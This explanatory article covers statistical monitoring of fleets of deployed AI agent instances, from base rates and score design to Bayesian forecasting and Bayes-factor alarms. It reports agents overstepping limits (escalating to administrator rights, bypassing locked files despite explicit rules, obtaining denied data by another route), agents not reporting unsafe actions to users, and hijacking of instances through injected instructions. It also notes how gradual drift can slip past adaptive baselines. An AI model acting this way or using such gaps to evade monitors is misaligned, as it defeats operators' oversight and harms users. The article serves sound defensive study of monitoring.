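# Detecting anomalous behaviour across fleets of deployed AI model instances

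## What counts as anomalous behaviour in a fleet of AI instances

Fleet anomaly detection uses statistics to find, among many running copies of an AI model, copies or groups of copies whose behaviour departs from what their operator had reason to expect. The operator is typically a company that has connected a language model to tools, such as a customer database or a payment system, and set it to work as an agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Because software is easy to copy, a company that runs one agent can soon run thousands, which together produce more text and actions than its staff could review. Operators therefore usually forecast normal behaviour and have people review only the cases where the forecast fails.

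Computer security researchers have tried since about 1980 to detect intrusions from machine logs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes anomaly detection as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. The vocabulary is less settled for AI agents. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that even common terminology was at an early stage.

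### Instances, traces and baselines

An instance is one running copy of an AI model with its own prompt (the standing instructions it works under), tools, memory and users. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) for most purposes define an instance more narrowly, as a context window (the text the model can take into account at once) plus the user who opened it, so a chat session is an instance. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out memory, which matters for an agent that works for weeks. A fleet is all the instances that one operator runs and monitors together, often with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Instances with identical weights can still behave differently because, as Chan and colleagues point out, users give them different instructions, attackers hijack some of them, and some malfunction.

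A trace is the recorded sequence of an instance's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the operator can get it, written reasoning. Traces are too long and varied to compare directly, so a program reduces each one to a number, the monitored score, and tracks it over time. The operator compares new scores with a baseline, which might be the instance's own past behaviour or its peers' behaviour in the same hour.

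A hypothetical online marketplace runs 10,000 customer-service instances. Each handles about 50 conversations an hour and can grant refunds of up to $100. The marketplace counts each instance's refunds every hour. In past months, the instances refunded 4% of conversations, an average of two per instance per hour, and chance variation produced hourly counts from zero to five or six. If conversations are independent, chance alone gives an instance eight or more refunds in about one hour out of 1,300, so eight would be a defensible threshold for an alarm.

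*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes monitoring as beginning with expected behaviour, a baseline and an acceptable range. Operators often lack these. Participants in the NIST workshops were still asking whether anyone had established baselines, and they wanted agreed thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review.

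### Anomaly, error, violation and harm

*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates significantly from some concept of normality. Whether an observation is anomalous therefore depends on the baseline. For example, *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) notes that a temperature of 35 °C in Germany is normal in summer and anomalous in winter. An anomaly need not be bad under this definition, and an anomaly, an error, a policy violation or a harm can each occur in the marketplace without any of the others.

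- Anomaly only: a manufacturer recalls a kettle, and the instances that serve kettle buyers refund 30 conversations out of 50. Every refund is correct and within the rules, and every customer gets what the law entitles them to.
- Error only: an instance promises a parcel for Tuesday that will come on Wednesday. The fleet gets about one delivery date in 200 wrong, so the mistake fits the baseline. No rule covers it, and the customer is at home on both days.
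- Policy violation only: company rules require a supervisor's approval before an instance waives return postage. The instances have skipped that step since launch, so the baseline includes it. This customer was entitled to the waiver, and any supervisor would have agreed.
- Harm only: a man passes every identity check with his former partner's details and asks where her order is going. The instance reads out the address, accurately and as the rules allow, in one of hundreds of such replies that hour. He uses it to find her.

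Some definitions in the literature do not keep these categories separate. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, counts both "unexpected" and "undesired" behaviour as anomalous, a definition that would cover both the kettle refunds and the postage waivers. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to a task's intent or a safety requirement, and that monitors for such behaviour need more context than a count provides.

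A statistical monitor compares instances with their usual behaviour, so it will miss any violation that was already common when the operator collected the baseline. Axelsson noted a related problem in security, where an attacker can gradually train an intrusion detector to treat his activity as normal. The postage case needs an explicit rule written in advance and a check on the steps as well as the result, since, as Naveed and colleagues observe, a monitor that checks only final answers can miss an unsafe action that led to a correct one. The kettle case needs someone who knows about the recall. Neither the refund count nor the rulebook helps detect the stolen identity.

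### Four patterns of departure

Suppose a customer pastes hidden instructions into a chat and one instance starts issuing refunds in 20 out of 50 conversations. This pattern, a single deviant instance, is the easiest to find because the instance now differs from both its own past behaviour and the other 9,999 instances.

A deviant subgroup is harder to see. Suppose 400 instances serve Portuguese customers, and a translator has rendered "may offer a refund" in their prompt as "should offer a refund". They now grant refunds in 6% of conversations. Each grants three an hour instead of two, well below the threshold of eight, and the fleet's total rises by only 2%, which a busy afternoon could explain. Together, though, the 400 grant about 1,200 refunds an hour against an expected 800, and chance would seldom shift that sum by more than about 80. But someone has to think of adding up those 400,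 and there are many possible ways to group instances. Chan and colleagues list groupings by user, client type, system version and prompt content.

In a common-mode change, all instances shift at once. The marketplace installs a new version of the model on Monday and the refund rate goes from 4% to 5% everywhere. Comparing instances with their peers reveals nothing, since the peers have moved too. Comparison with the previous week does: the fleet grants 25,000 refunds an hour, up from 20,000, where independent luck would account for a few hundred either way. (Copies of one model tend to err together, so the true margin is wider than that.)

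Finally, 300 instances each grant one additional refund a day. Each refund is under $100 and follows a plausible complaint, but all the money reaches the same bank account. Every score and every conversation is ordinary. This is a collective anomaly, which *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) describes as a set of observations that is anomalous as a whole even if each one is normal in isolation. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* gives the textbook example of a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week. Her withdrawals are all in one account, whereas the marketplace's refunds are spread over 300 traces, and only a comparison of payees would connect them.

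One outsider who has found a prompt that works could produce this coordinated pattern without the instances conspiring. An instance could also produce it by delegating. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a personalised influence campaign, and an instance that creates many descendants, each of which works on one person. They propose an identifier that links every descendant to its ancestor, so that an investigator can piece the campaign together.

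### How many alarms are true

Four quantities describe how well a monitor works. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that trigger an alarm, and the detection probability is the share of aberrant cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by aberrant cases. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm for it. In March 2026, for example, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

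A detection probability means little without the size of the fault it refers to. With its threshold at eight refunds, the marketplace has a false-alarm rate just under 0.1%. An instance that issues refunds in 23% of its conversations crosses the threshold in about 92% of hours, so an alarm usually comes within the first hour. An instance whose refund rate only doubles, from 4% to 8%, crosses it in about 4% of hours, so an alarm takes nearly a day on average.

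Precision also depends on how rare aberrant instances are. Suppose the marketplace's monitor scores all 10,000 instances every hour, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and catches 90% of aberrant cases. If two instances are aberrant, the monitor raises about 10 false alarms an hour from the 9,998 ordinary instances and, on average, 1.8 true alarms from the two aberrant ones.

precision = 1.8 / (1.8 + 10) ≈ 15%

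About 85% of the alarms are false, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one ordinary instance in a thousand. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook how rare the target is and expect most alarms to be real.

Reducing false alarms improves precision far more than detecting more faults does. Raising the detection probability from 90% to 100% lifts precision only to about 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% lifts it to 64%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be true. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% were true.

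Axelsson believed that low precision would teach a security officer to ignore every alarm, even at a rate that might seem tolerable, such as ten false alarms an hour, and even if the officer had time to investigate them all. His evidence was indirect, because no one had yet run such experiments in computer security. He relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, who seemed to stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

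Published performance figures need careful reading because researchers use the same terms for different quantities. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) collects conflicting formulas for "false alarm rate". Some divide false alarms by ordinary cases, some divide them by all alarms, and some give the share of attacks the detector missed. For the marketplace's single monitor, these formulas give 0.1%, 85% and 10%. Erbacher also objects to accuracy, the share of all cases a detector labels correctly, because ordinary cases make up nearly all of the total. The marketplace's monitor is 99.9% accurate, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would score slightly higher.

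The example also assumes numbers that an operator may not have. Measuring a detection probability requires a set of cases already labelled as aberrant or ordinary, and the NIST workshops named the lack of such data as a barrier. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine include a test in live production. The calculation covers a single hour, but a monitor that tests the same fleet every hour needs further protection against false alarms.

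### The cost of logging and review

The marketplace needs alarms because its instances hold 500,000 conversations an hour, too many for people to read. Erbacher uses a rate of 12 security alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, reading every conversation would require more than 41,000 people working at any moment. For network traffic, he calculated that handling false positives on 0.37% of data packets would alone require about 37,000 analysts per shift.

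In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Tech Policy Press, July 2026), Srikumar and Nguyen use the case of a bank to examine the costs of monitoring. The bank's agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractical, though they give no price. More money would not fully solve the problem, because the data sits with several companies that do not share it.

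Automated checking uses computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to screen conversations for forbidden content. These initially added over 20% to the computing power needed to run the model. Anthropic cut the overhead to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and reserving the more intensive analysis for the small share that check flags. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that compares such systems, notes the drawback that the stronger classifier never examines what the lightweight one lets through.

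Monitoring agents as they use tools still appears to be more expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that its monitoring in training and evaluation added an overhead of roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company has since extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use by its flagship model in external deployment, again at significant cost.

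People still have to judge what automated systems flag. At Erbacher's pace, one reviewer could handle the marketplace's roughly 12 alarms an hour, but a refund dispute or a credit decision may take longer to review than a network alert. Srikumar and Nguyen's bank reviewer must decide whether an agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking and skill in sorting alerts. OpenAI gives its staff up to 30 minutes to establish that a flag is false before they are expected to pause the activity. If every alarm took that long, the marketplace would need six reviewers around the clock. Srikumar and Nguyen add that 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

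Most proposals therefore involve examining only some activity closely. CNCF's *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), a practitioner account, describes automated checks of every finished session for loops, high cost and tool errors, with people reviewing only the flagged sessions. Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies match monitoring to risk, so that an agent running compliance checks on loans gets more scrutiny than one summarising meeting notes. They also note that network engineers learned to log a sample, such as one packet in 1,000.

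Sampling suits some of the four patterns better than others. If the marketplace read one conversation in 1,000, about 42 people could keep up, and they would soon notice a large change across the whole fleet. But they would see only one conversation from each instance every 20 hours. To catch a lone deviant sooner, the marketplace has to compute a score from every trace.

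## Turning agent behaviour into quantities that can be monitored

The marketplace's hourly refund count is a crude monitored score because it captures only whether a refund went out in each conversation. Operators can compute many other scores from the same traces, and the choice of score matters because no later forecast can recover information that the score omits.

### From trace to score

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives a general form. Each completed interaction is a triple:

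Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ)

Pₜ is the prompt or other context at step t, Rₜ is the model's response, and Uₜ is the feedback that follows from a user, a tool or the environment. The score is a function of that interaction and its history:

Sₜ = φₜ(Xₜ, Fₜ₋₁)

Fₜ₋₁ stands for everything on record up to the previous step, and φₜ is the rule that turns the record into a number.

Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp and the instance issues a $90 refund. One rule gives this interaction a score of 1 because it contains a refund, regardless of the customer's history. Another rule adds up the customer's refunds for the month, so the same interaction scores 90 for a new customer and 450 for one who has already had four such refunds that month.

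Xie includes history because interactions depend on earlier ones, as when users adapt to previous replies or tool results feed into later prompts. Xie also recommends starting from the observable record, because internal computations differ between models and operators often cannot inspect them. No single score serves every purpose. Xie's candidates include corrections by people, the consistency of answers with retrieved documents, and the error rate for one group of users.

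### Four kinds of score

Event counts take the least effort to produce. A program counts tool calls, refusals, error messages or retries after a denied request, and a reviewer can tell at once why a count was high. Omissions are harder to count because there is no event to record, as when the marketplace's instances waived return postage without asking a supervisor. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system for exploring large collections of traces in which a model predicts the text that a missing step would have produced, searches for that text, and compares groups of runs.

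An operator who knows the task can instead list its required steps. Dubey (2026) tested two such checks in a single-author preprint, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. One recomputed each run's stated total from the tool results, and the other checked that the agent had made every required call. In 120 new runs, they caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. Handling a customer complaint, however, seldom involves a fixed list of steps that can be checked this way.

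Sequence models learn the usual course of a trace from past runs, without needing a list of steps, and score each new step by how far it departs from the prediction. Dubey's version reduces a step to between 43 and 60 numbers, which describe its text, the model's confidence in its words, the tool it called and the time it took. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers, and the score accumulates its errors. In tests on nine sets of agent runs with injected faults, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops. It caught at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document, after which an agent can still produce an ordinary sequence.

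The learned baseline is also specific to one deployment. Dubey fitted the monitor to runs of one model, Qwen 2.5, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1, on matched tasks. The monitor ranked a failed run above a healthy one only about half the time, no better than chance, and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After refitting, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 89% of the time. An operator who switches models should therefore expect to refit the monitor. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing failed runs, with a baseline meant to be more portable. The system's sequence model learns from 21,143 successful runs, mostly coding and terminal work, but uses only general features such as the order of calls and whether they succeeded.

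A language-model judge, a second model that reads the trace and rates it against written criteria, can take account of meaning. It is expensive: Dubey puts the cost of judging every step above that of running the agent. It also makes mistakes. In Dubey's test, a judge using Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It found all 21 cases in which an agent had wandered from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted context, a fault that the sequence monitor caught every time on the same set of runs. That is a good reason to use both. (A judge's ratings can also shift when its developer updates it, even if the fleet has not changed.)

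Counts, sequence models and judges usually work from a log that the agent's own software writes. System-level records come from outside that software and show which programs ran, which files they opened and which connections they made. In a product announcement covered in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the security company Sysdig reports about seven operating-system processes for every action in an agent's log. Its chief technology officer argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but cannot rewrite its interactions with the system, so any mismatch between the two records is a warning. The process count is Sysdig's own figure, and the announcement includes no detection rates. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* points out that system-level records contain little about the agent's task, so someone has to match each process to the instance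 and request behind it.

### Two detectors for whole traces

Because labelled failures are scarce, two research groups made their own.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 37,625 expert traces covering 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. A model discarded those with faulty reasoning, leaving 34,436. The researchers then changed one step in each trace and had a language model write the rest so that it followed from the change. Some changes made the task fail, through bad reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others added pointless loops and detours, or made the agent carry on when the task was already finished or impossible. This produced 31,742 anomalous traces, each with a known first error and paired with its original.

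They used most of these pairs to train Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to label a trace as normal or anomalous and identify the first faulty step. They compared the trained model with four baselines of similar or slightly larger size, including the original Qwen3-4B. The baselines were given instructions but no special training.

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that learns from normal traces alone. The researchers built two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests, and collected 1,300 normal traces from each. TraceAegis derives the usual order of tool calls from these traces and splits the traces into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that the agent sends patients with knee pain to orthopaedics. The detector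 flags a new trace if it contains an unfamiliar unit or if the conditions for a familiar one do not hold.

The researchers made two sets of 150 anomalies for each agent. The first set contained unfamiliar sequences, which they produced by giving the agent improper tasks or planting malicious instructions in tool results. The second set contained familiar sequences with the wrong content, which they produced by corrupting details such as the department recommended for back pain. Five general-purpose language models served as baselines.

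The table gives the best result in each test. F1 combines precision and detection probability in one figure, with 100% as a perfect score.

| Test | Best baseline, F1 | Detector, F1 | First faulty step located: best baseline / detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD, tasks included in training | 70.4% | 81.8% | 9.1% / 53.8% |
| TrajAD, embodied tasks left out of training | 70.9% | 83.1% | 11.5% / 38.3% |
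| TraceAegis, hospital agent | 86.5% | 96.5% | not reported |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | 84.6% | 93.6% | not reported |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues counted an error as located only if the model gave the right step number and described the error in words that roughly matched the reference. They added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing. They conclude that general-purpose models fail at this task regardless of size, but their largest baseline had only eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest judges available.

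Sequence models can also miss where a failure began, because the score may rise only when the failure becomes obvious. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a run in which the agent failed to identify the right tool at step 1. The detector gave that step a low score and reacted strongly only at step 11, when the agent said it could not reach the log it needed.

In the purchasing test, TraceAegis was much better at detecting unfamiliar sequences than wrong content. It caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences whichever language model it used. Of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, it missed 20 with its two strongest models and 86 with its weakest.

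Neither detector is ready to screen a whole fleet on its own. Half the traces in TrajAD's test set were anomalous, and its precision and detection probability were both about 83%. If those figures describe the anomalous class, TrajAD wrongly flagged about 17% of normal traces. At that rate, in a fleet where one trace in 1,000 is anomalous, only about one alarm in 200 would be for a real anomaly. The figures for TraceAegis with its DeepSeek-V3 model imply false-alarm rates of about 3% for the hospital agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. Both are far above the 0.1% rate of the marketplace's refund monitor.

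### Constructed failures and real ones

Human reviewers checked 500 of the TrajAD traces and agreed with the labelled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled faulty step in 94.5%. This supports the labels, but it does not show that deployed agents fail in the same way. A language model wrote the rest of each altered trace and was instructed to stay consistent with the error, whereas a deployed agent might notice its mistake and recover. The normal traces are unaltered originals, so a detector might also learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote the anomalies. The test on embodied tasks does not rule this out, because the same procedure produced its anomalies.

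A red team, a group that a company authorises to attack its own systems, also tested TraceAegis. It targeted an agent that a technology company uses to look for software vulnerabilities, so the test was closer to deployment than a simulated clinic. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. But the red team designed those attacks, and Liu, Ruan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test. That omission matters because false-alarm rates can be high. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites another detector, developed on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data.

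Dubey directly compared injected faults with natural ones. Thirty runs without injected faults produced 11 failures. Seven agents stopped without finishing, three invented a figure, and one mixed in material that its sources did not support. The statistical monitors caught one of the three inventions and ranked the failures no better than chance. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven unfinished runs. The sample is tiny, and Dubey had raised the randomness of the agents' output, which made even healthy runs look anomalous.

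Timing may be a more general problem. In a collection of 771 failed traces from another research group, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, which leaves little time for a score to accumulate evidence. Dubey's monitor caught 4.8% of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs.

Constructed tests are more realistic when they start from real sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut genuine coding sessions partway through and had a model simulate the user and the tools from there. A judge then compared each continuation with a genuine session and chose the more realistic one. It chose the continuations 42% of the time. In the same kind of comparison, it chose the untouched source sessions 43% of the time and scenarios written from scratch 29% of the time. The continuations came from just ten sessions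 and steer agents towards particular misbehaviour, so an operator cannot use them to estimate how often that misbehaviour occurs in deployment.

### A refused request and another route

Suppose a customer asks a marketplace's AI instance where her parcel is going. The instance queries the customer database and is denied access, so it calls the parcel-tracking tool, which it has permission to use, and finds the address. The instance has done well if the company restricted the database to reduce its load and approved tracking as the alternative, but it has bypassed a safeguard if the company meant to keep addresses private and forgot about the tracking tool.

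| Score | What it registers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Event count | One denial and no retry, unless the rule also counts other tools that hold the same data | Whether the tracking call was a workaround |
| Sequence model | An improbable step, if instances rarely turn to tracking after a denial | Whether the step was acceptable, however rare or common |
| Language-model judge | An attempt to get the denied information elsewhere | Whether the refusal covered the address or only the database |
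| System-level record | Two ordinary network requests | Why the instance made them |

A denial by itself is weak evidence of anomalous behaviour. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, treats denials as part of normal operation, because agents explore their options and users have not always granted the permissions a task needs. Operators can set the agent to ask the user for permission, or to retry until the system grants it automatically. Under the second setting, a high retry count is expected.

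The wording of the refusal can also affect how an agent responds. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the design of the software that runs an agent, warns that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. It recommends a message that names the person or rule behind the refusal, states that the action did not happen and, for firm rules, forbids workarounds. An operator who rewrites the message may therefore change the retry rate across the fleet without changing the model.

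In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found that agent programs running the same model, GPT-5, behaved very differently. They asked agents to summarise a file that the agents lacked permission to read, on a machine that let them take administrator rights without a password. With one program, agents escalated their privileges in 14 of 18 runs. With two others, they did so in one of 18. A fleet that mixes such programs would need a separate baseline for each. Monitoring also needs a trace of the agent's actions, because the conversation the user sees can omit unsafe behaviour. Across 2,000 runs with simulated errors of several kinds, about 65% included unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, and in half of those the agent did not report it to the user.

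Lim and Neo's judging instructions show how much context a verdict requires. In one scenario, an agent has to edit a file but finds it locked. The judge reads the whole session to learn what the user wanted, but scores only the agent's actions after the point where the session was cut. It decides whether the agent unlocked the file or wrote the protected content by another route, and marks verdicts near the limit of what the user authorised as tough calls. An explicit rule makes the decision easier. When the project's instructions prohibited bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them, while Kimi K3 continued.

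A reviewer judging the parcel case would need the customer's request, the reason for the refusal, any instructions about alternatives, and the source of the information in the tracking call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a log that records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's prompt or an earlier tool result, and whether that result was trustworthy. Logs with this much detail are uncommon. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* found that agent logs record permissions and reasoning less consistently than inputs, outputs and timings.

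If the marketplace recorded what information each denial covered, it could score an instance 1 whenever it obtained the denied information by another route within ten steps, and 0 otherwise. This rule uses the history, as Xie's formula allows, and would distinguish the parcel case from ordinary tracking calls. A person or a well-informed judge would still have to decide whether the company objected.

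## Forecasting behaviour with Bayesian state-space models

The marketplace needs a forecast to judge whether a score is unusual. The threshold of eight refunds an hour assumed a constant average, but an instance's normal rate changes when a holiday brings different customers or an engineer edits the prompt. A state-space model allows for this by separating each score into an unseen level, which moves slowly, and short-lived noise around it. Chen, Banks and West (2018), in *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling and Monitoring of Network Flows*, made this separation for visitor traffic on a news website. They argue that an operator must characterise normal variation before looking for anomalies. The models in this section are also Bayesian, meaning that they describe the level with a probability distribution and update that distribution by Bayes' rule after each new score.

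### The local-level model

The simplest version, the local-level model, has two equations:

Observation: yₜ = μₜ + vₜ, with vₜ ~ N(0, V)

State: μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + wₜ, with wₜ ~ N(0, W)

N(0, V) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance V. Suppose the marketplace tracks the average number of tool calls an instance makes per conversation. The observation equation relates one hour's average, yₜ, to the instance's underlying level, μₜ. The noise vₜ comes from the mix of conversations in that hour, since a question about a missing parcel takes more calls than one about opening times. The state equation lets the level shift by a small amount wₜ each hour, as customers or products change.

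At the end of each hour, the monitor stores an estimate of the level, m, and the variance of that estimate, C. Suppose m is 6.0 and C is 0.03, and the operator has set V at 0.12 and W at 0.01. The monitor then handles the next hour in four steps.

1. Widen the estimate. The level may have moved, so its variance grows to R = C + W = 0.04.
2. Forecast the score. The predictive mean is f = m = 6.0 and the predictive variance is Q = R + V = 0.16, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. If the model is right, about 95% of scores will fall between 5.2 and 6.8.
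3. Measure the error. The instance averages 7.2 calls, so the forecast error is e = 7.2 − 6.0 = 1.2. Dividing by 0.4 gives a standardised forecast error of 3.0. An error at least this large, in either direction, has a probability of 0.27%, or about one hour in 370.
4. Update the estimate. The gain, A = R/Q = 0.25, is the share of the error that the model attributes to a change in level. The new estimate is 6.0 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 6.3, with variance A × V = 0.03.

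This cycle is called a Kalman filter. The standardised error puts all instances on one scale. A jump of 1.2 calls is unusual here but would be routine for an instance whose average often changes by two. The gain determines how quickly the baseline follows the instance, and it is higher when the level changes more relative to the noise in the scores.

The update moves the baseline towards the instance's recent behaviour, which can hide a persistent anomaly. If the instance goes on averaging 7.2 calls, the standardised errors over four hours are 3.0, 2.25, 1.7 and 1.3. By the fourth hour the score looks ordinary, although the instance is still behaving as it did when it set off the alarm.

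Because the correction is proportional to the error, a single extreme reading can also change the estimate a lot. *Aspects of recursive Bayesian estimation*, Mike West's doctoral thesis, develops filters that are more robust to outliers and includes an application to monitoring kidney-transplant patients.

Gaps in the data are easier to handle. If an instance is idle for eight hours, the monitor skips the update and keeps adding W to the variance of the level. That variance reaches 0.12 by the next forecast, which raises the gain to 0.5. The same score of 7.2 then produces a standardised error of about 2.4 instead of 3.0, because the level has had longer to change unobserved.

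### Forecasting a count of retries

A normal distribution suits averages but not small counts, which cannot be negative and are often zero. Chen, Irie and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data*, use a model designed for counts, again with website traffic. Applied to the marketplace, it can forecast how often an instance retries a request after a refusal:

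xₜ ~ Poisson(nₜφₜ)

Here xₜ is the number of retries in an hour and φₜ is the unseen retry rate. The known factor nₜ adjusts for how many chances the instance had to retry, and could be the number of refusals it received divided by the usual number. In an ordinary hour, nₜ is 1.

The monitor represents the retry rate with a gamma distribution, Gamma(r, c), whose mean, r/c, is the estimated rate. Loosely, r is the number of retries observed and c is the number of hours of observation. If the distribution after the latest hour is Gamma(20, 10), as if the monitor had counted 20 retries in ten hours, the estimated rate is two retries an hour.

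The rate may change before the next hour, so the model multiplies both numbers by a discount factor, here 0.9, to get Gamma(18, 9). The mean is still two, but the distribution is wider because the model has discarded a tenth of its evidence. Discounting has the same purpose as adding W in the local-level model. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (West, 2020) describes discount factors as a standard way to set the variance of the state's movements. They are easier to interpret than W because each factor corresponds to an amount of evidence. With a factor of 0.9, the evidence settles at the equivalent of ten hours, and with 0.99, at 100 hours.

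Averaging the Poisson distribution over all the rates that Gamma(18, 9) allows gives the forecast, a negative binomial distribution:

P(x) = [Γ(18 + x) / (Γ(18) x!)] × (9/10)¹⁸ × (1/10)ˣ

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The forecast mean is two retries, and the probability of seven or more in an hour is about 0.7%, or one hour in 134. If the monitor had used a fixed rate of two, the probability would have been 0.45%. Ignoring uncertainty about the rate therefore makes ordinary behaviour look more suspicious than it is.

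Adjusting for opportunity matters even more. If the instance received twice as many refusals as usual, the forecast mean would be four and the probability of seven or more retries would be 13%. A faulty permission setting could double the refusals for thousands of instances at once, and a monitor without this adjustment would flag many of them even though they were behaving normally.

Now suppose the instance makes seven retries in an ordinary hour. The update adds seven to the first number and one to the second:

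Gamma(18, 9) → Gamma(25, 10)

The anomaly raises the estimated rate from 2 to 2.5, so it becomes part of the baseline, as in the local-level model. The probability of seven or more retries in the next hour nearly triples, to about 2%. After 24 consecutive hours with seven retries each, the estimated rate would be 6.6, and seven retries would be normal under the forecast.

A discount factor of 0.99 would make the estimate adapt more slowly. Starting from the same rate of two but with 100 hours of evidence, a count of seven raises the estimate only to 2.05. But after a harmless change, the model would also take about 69 hours to cover half the distance to the new rate, compared with about seven hours at 0.9. Someone who can raise the rate gradually can exploit either setting, but would have to raise it more slowly at 0.99.

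Past data can help in choosing the discount factor. Chen, Irie and colleagues run the model with several discount factors and, for each one, multiply together the probabilities the model gave to the counts that followed. The factor with the highest product forecast best. But if a fleet's past data contain an unnoticed fault, this test may select the factor that adapted to the fault most readily.

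### Monitoring with Bayes factors

An observation can have a low probability under the forecast without another explanation being better. In *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, West and Harrison (1986) described a way to monitor a forecasting model, automatically reject outliers and adapt to abrupt changes. They illustrated the method with two applications and later covered it in a textbook. Chen, Irie and colleagues adapted it to counts, following the textbook's advice on thresholds.

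The method compares the routine forecast with a deliberately vaguer one. The alternative has the same mean but a much smaller discount factor, so it allows for a large change in the rate in either direction. The operator does not have to specify what a fault would look like. In the retry example, a factor of 0.1 turns Gamma(20, 10) into Gamma(2, 1). The Bayes factor, H, is the probability of the observed count under the routine forecast divided by its probability under the alternative:

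H = P(count | routine) / P(count | alternative)

| Retries in the hour | Routine | Alternative | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 18.8% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 4.7% | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.52% | 1.56% | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.047% | 0.49% | 0.096 |

A value above 1 favours the routine model. Seven retries are three times as probable under the alternative, which is only mild evidence of a change. Chen, Irie and colleagues give 0.1 as an example threshold, and the value would fall below it at nine retries but not at seven.

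A Bayes factor must be combined with the base rate to give the probability that something has changed. Suppose a real change occurs in one instance-hour in 1,000. The odds in favour of the routine model start at 999 to 1, and a factor of 0.096 reduces them to about 96 to 1, so the routine explanation is still far more probable after nine retries. The threshold would also trigger about six false alarms an hour across 10,000 ordinary instances, because each makes nine or more retries in about one hour in 1,600.

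Smaller excesses become informative when they persist, so the monitor keeps a cumulative Bayes factor, L, and a run length, the number of hours included in L. While L is below 1, the monitor multiplies it by each new hour's factor and adds one to the run length. Once L reaches 1 or more, the accumulated evidence no longer counts against the routine model, and the next hour starts a new run. This method resembles the cumulative sum, or cusum, a standard tool in industrial quality control that adds up small deviations until their total crosses a limit. *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums* (1994) sets out a formal relation between cusums and Bayesian decisions.

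The next table follows an instance that makes seven retries an hour for four hours, starting from the usual rate of two.

| Hour | Forecast mean | Bayes factor for the hour | Cumulative factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.83 | 0.099 |

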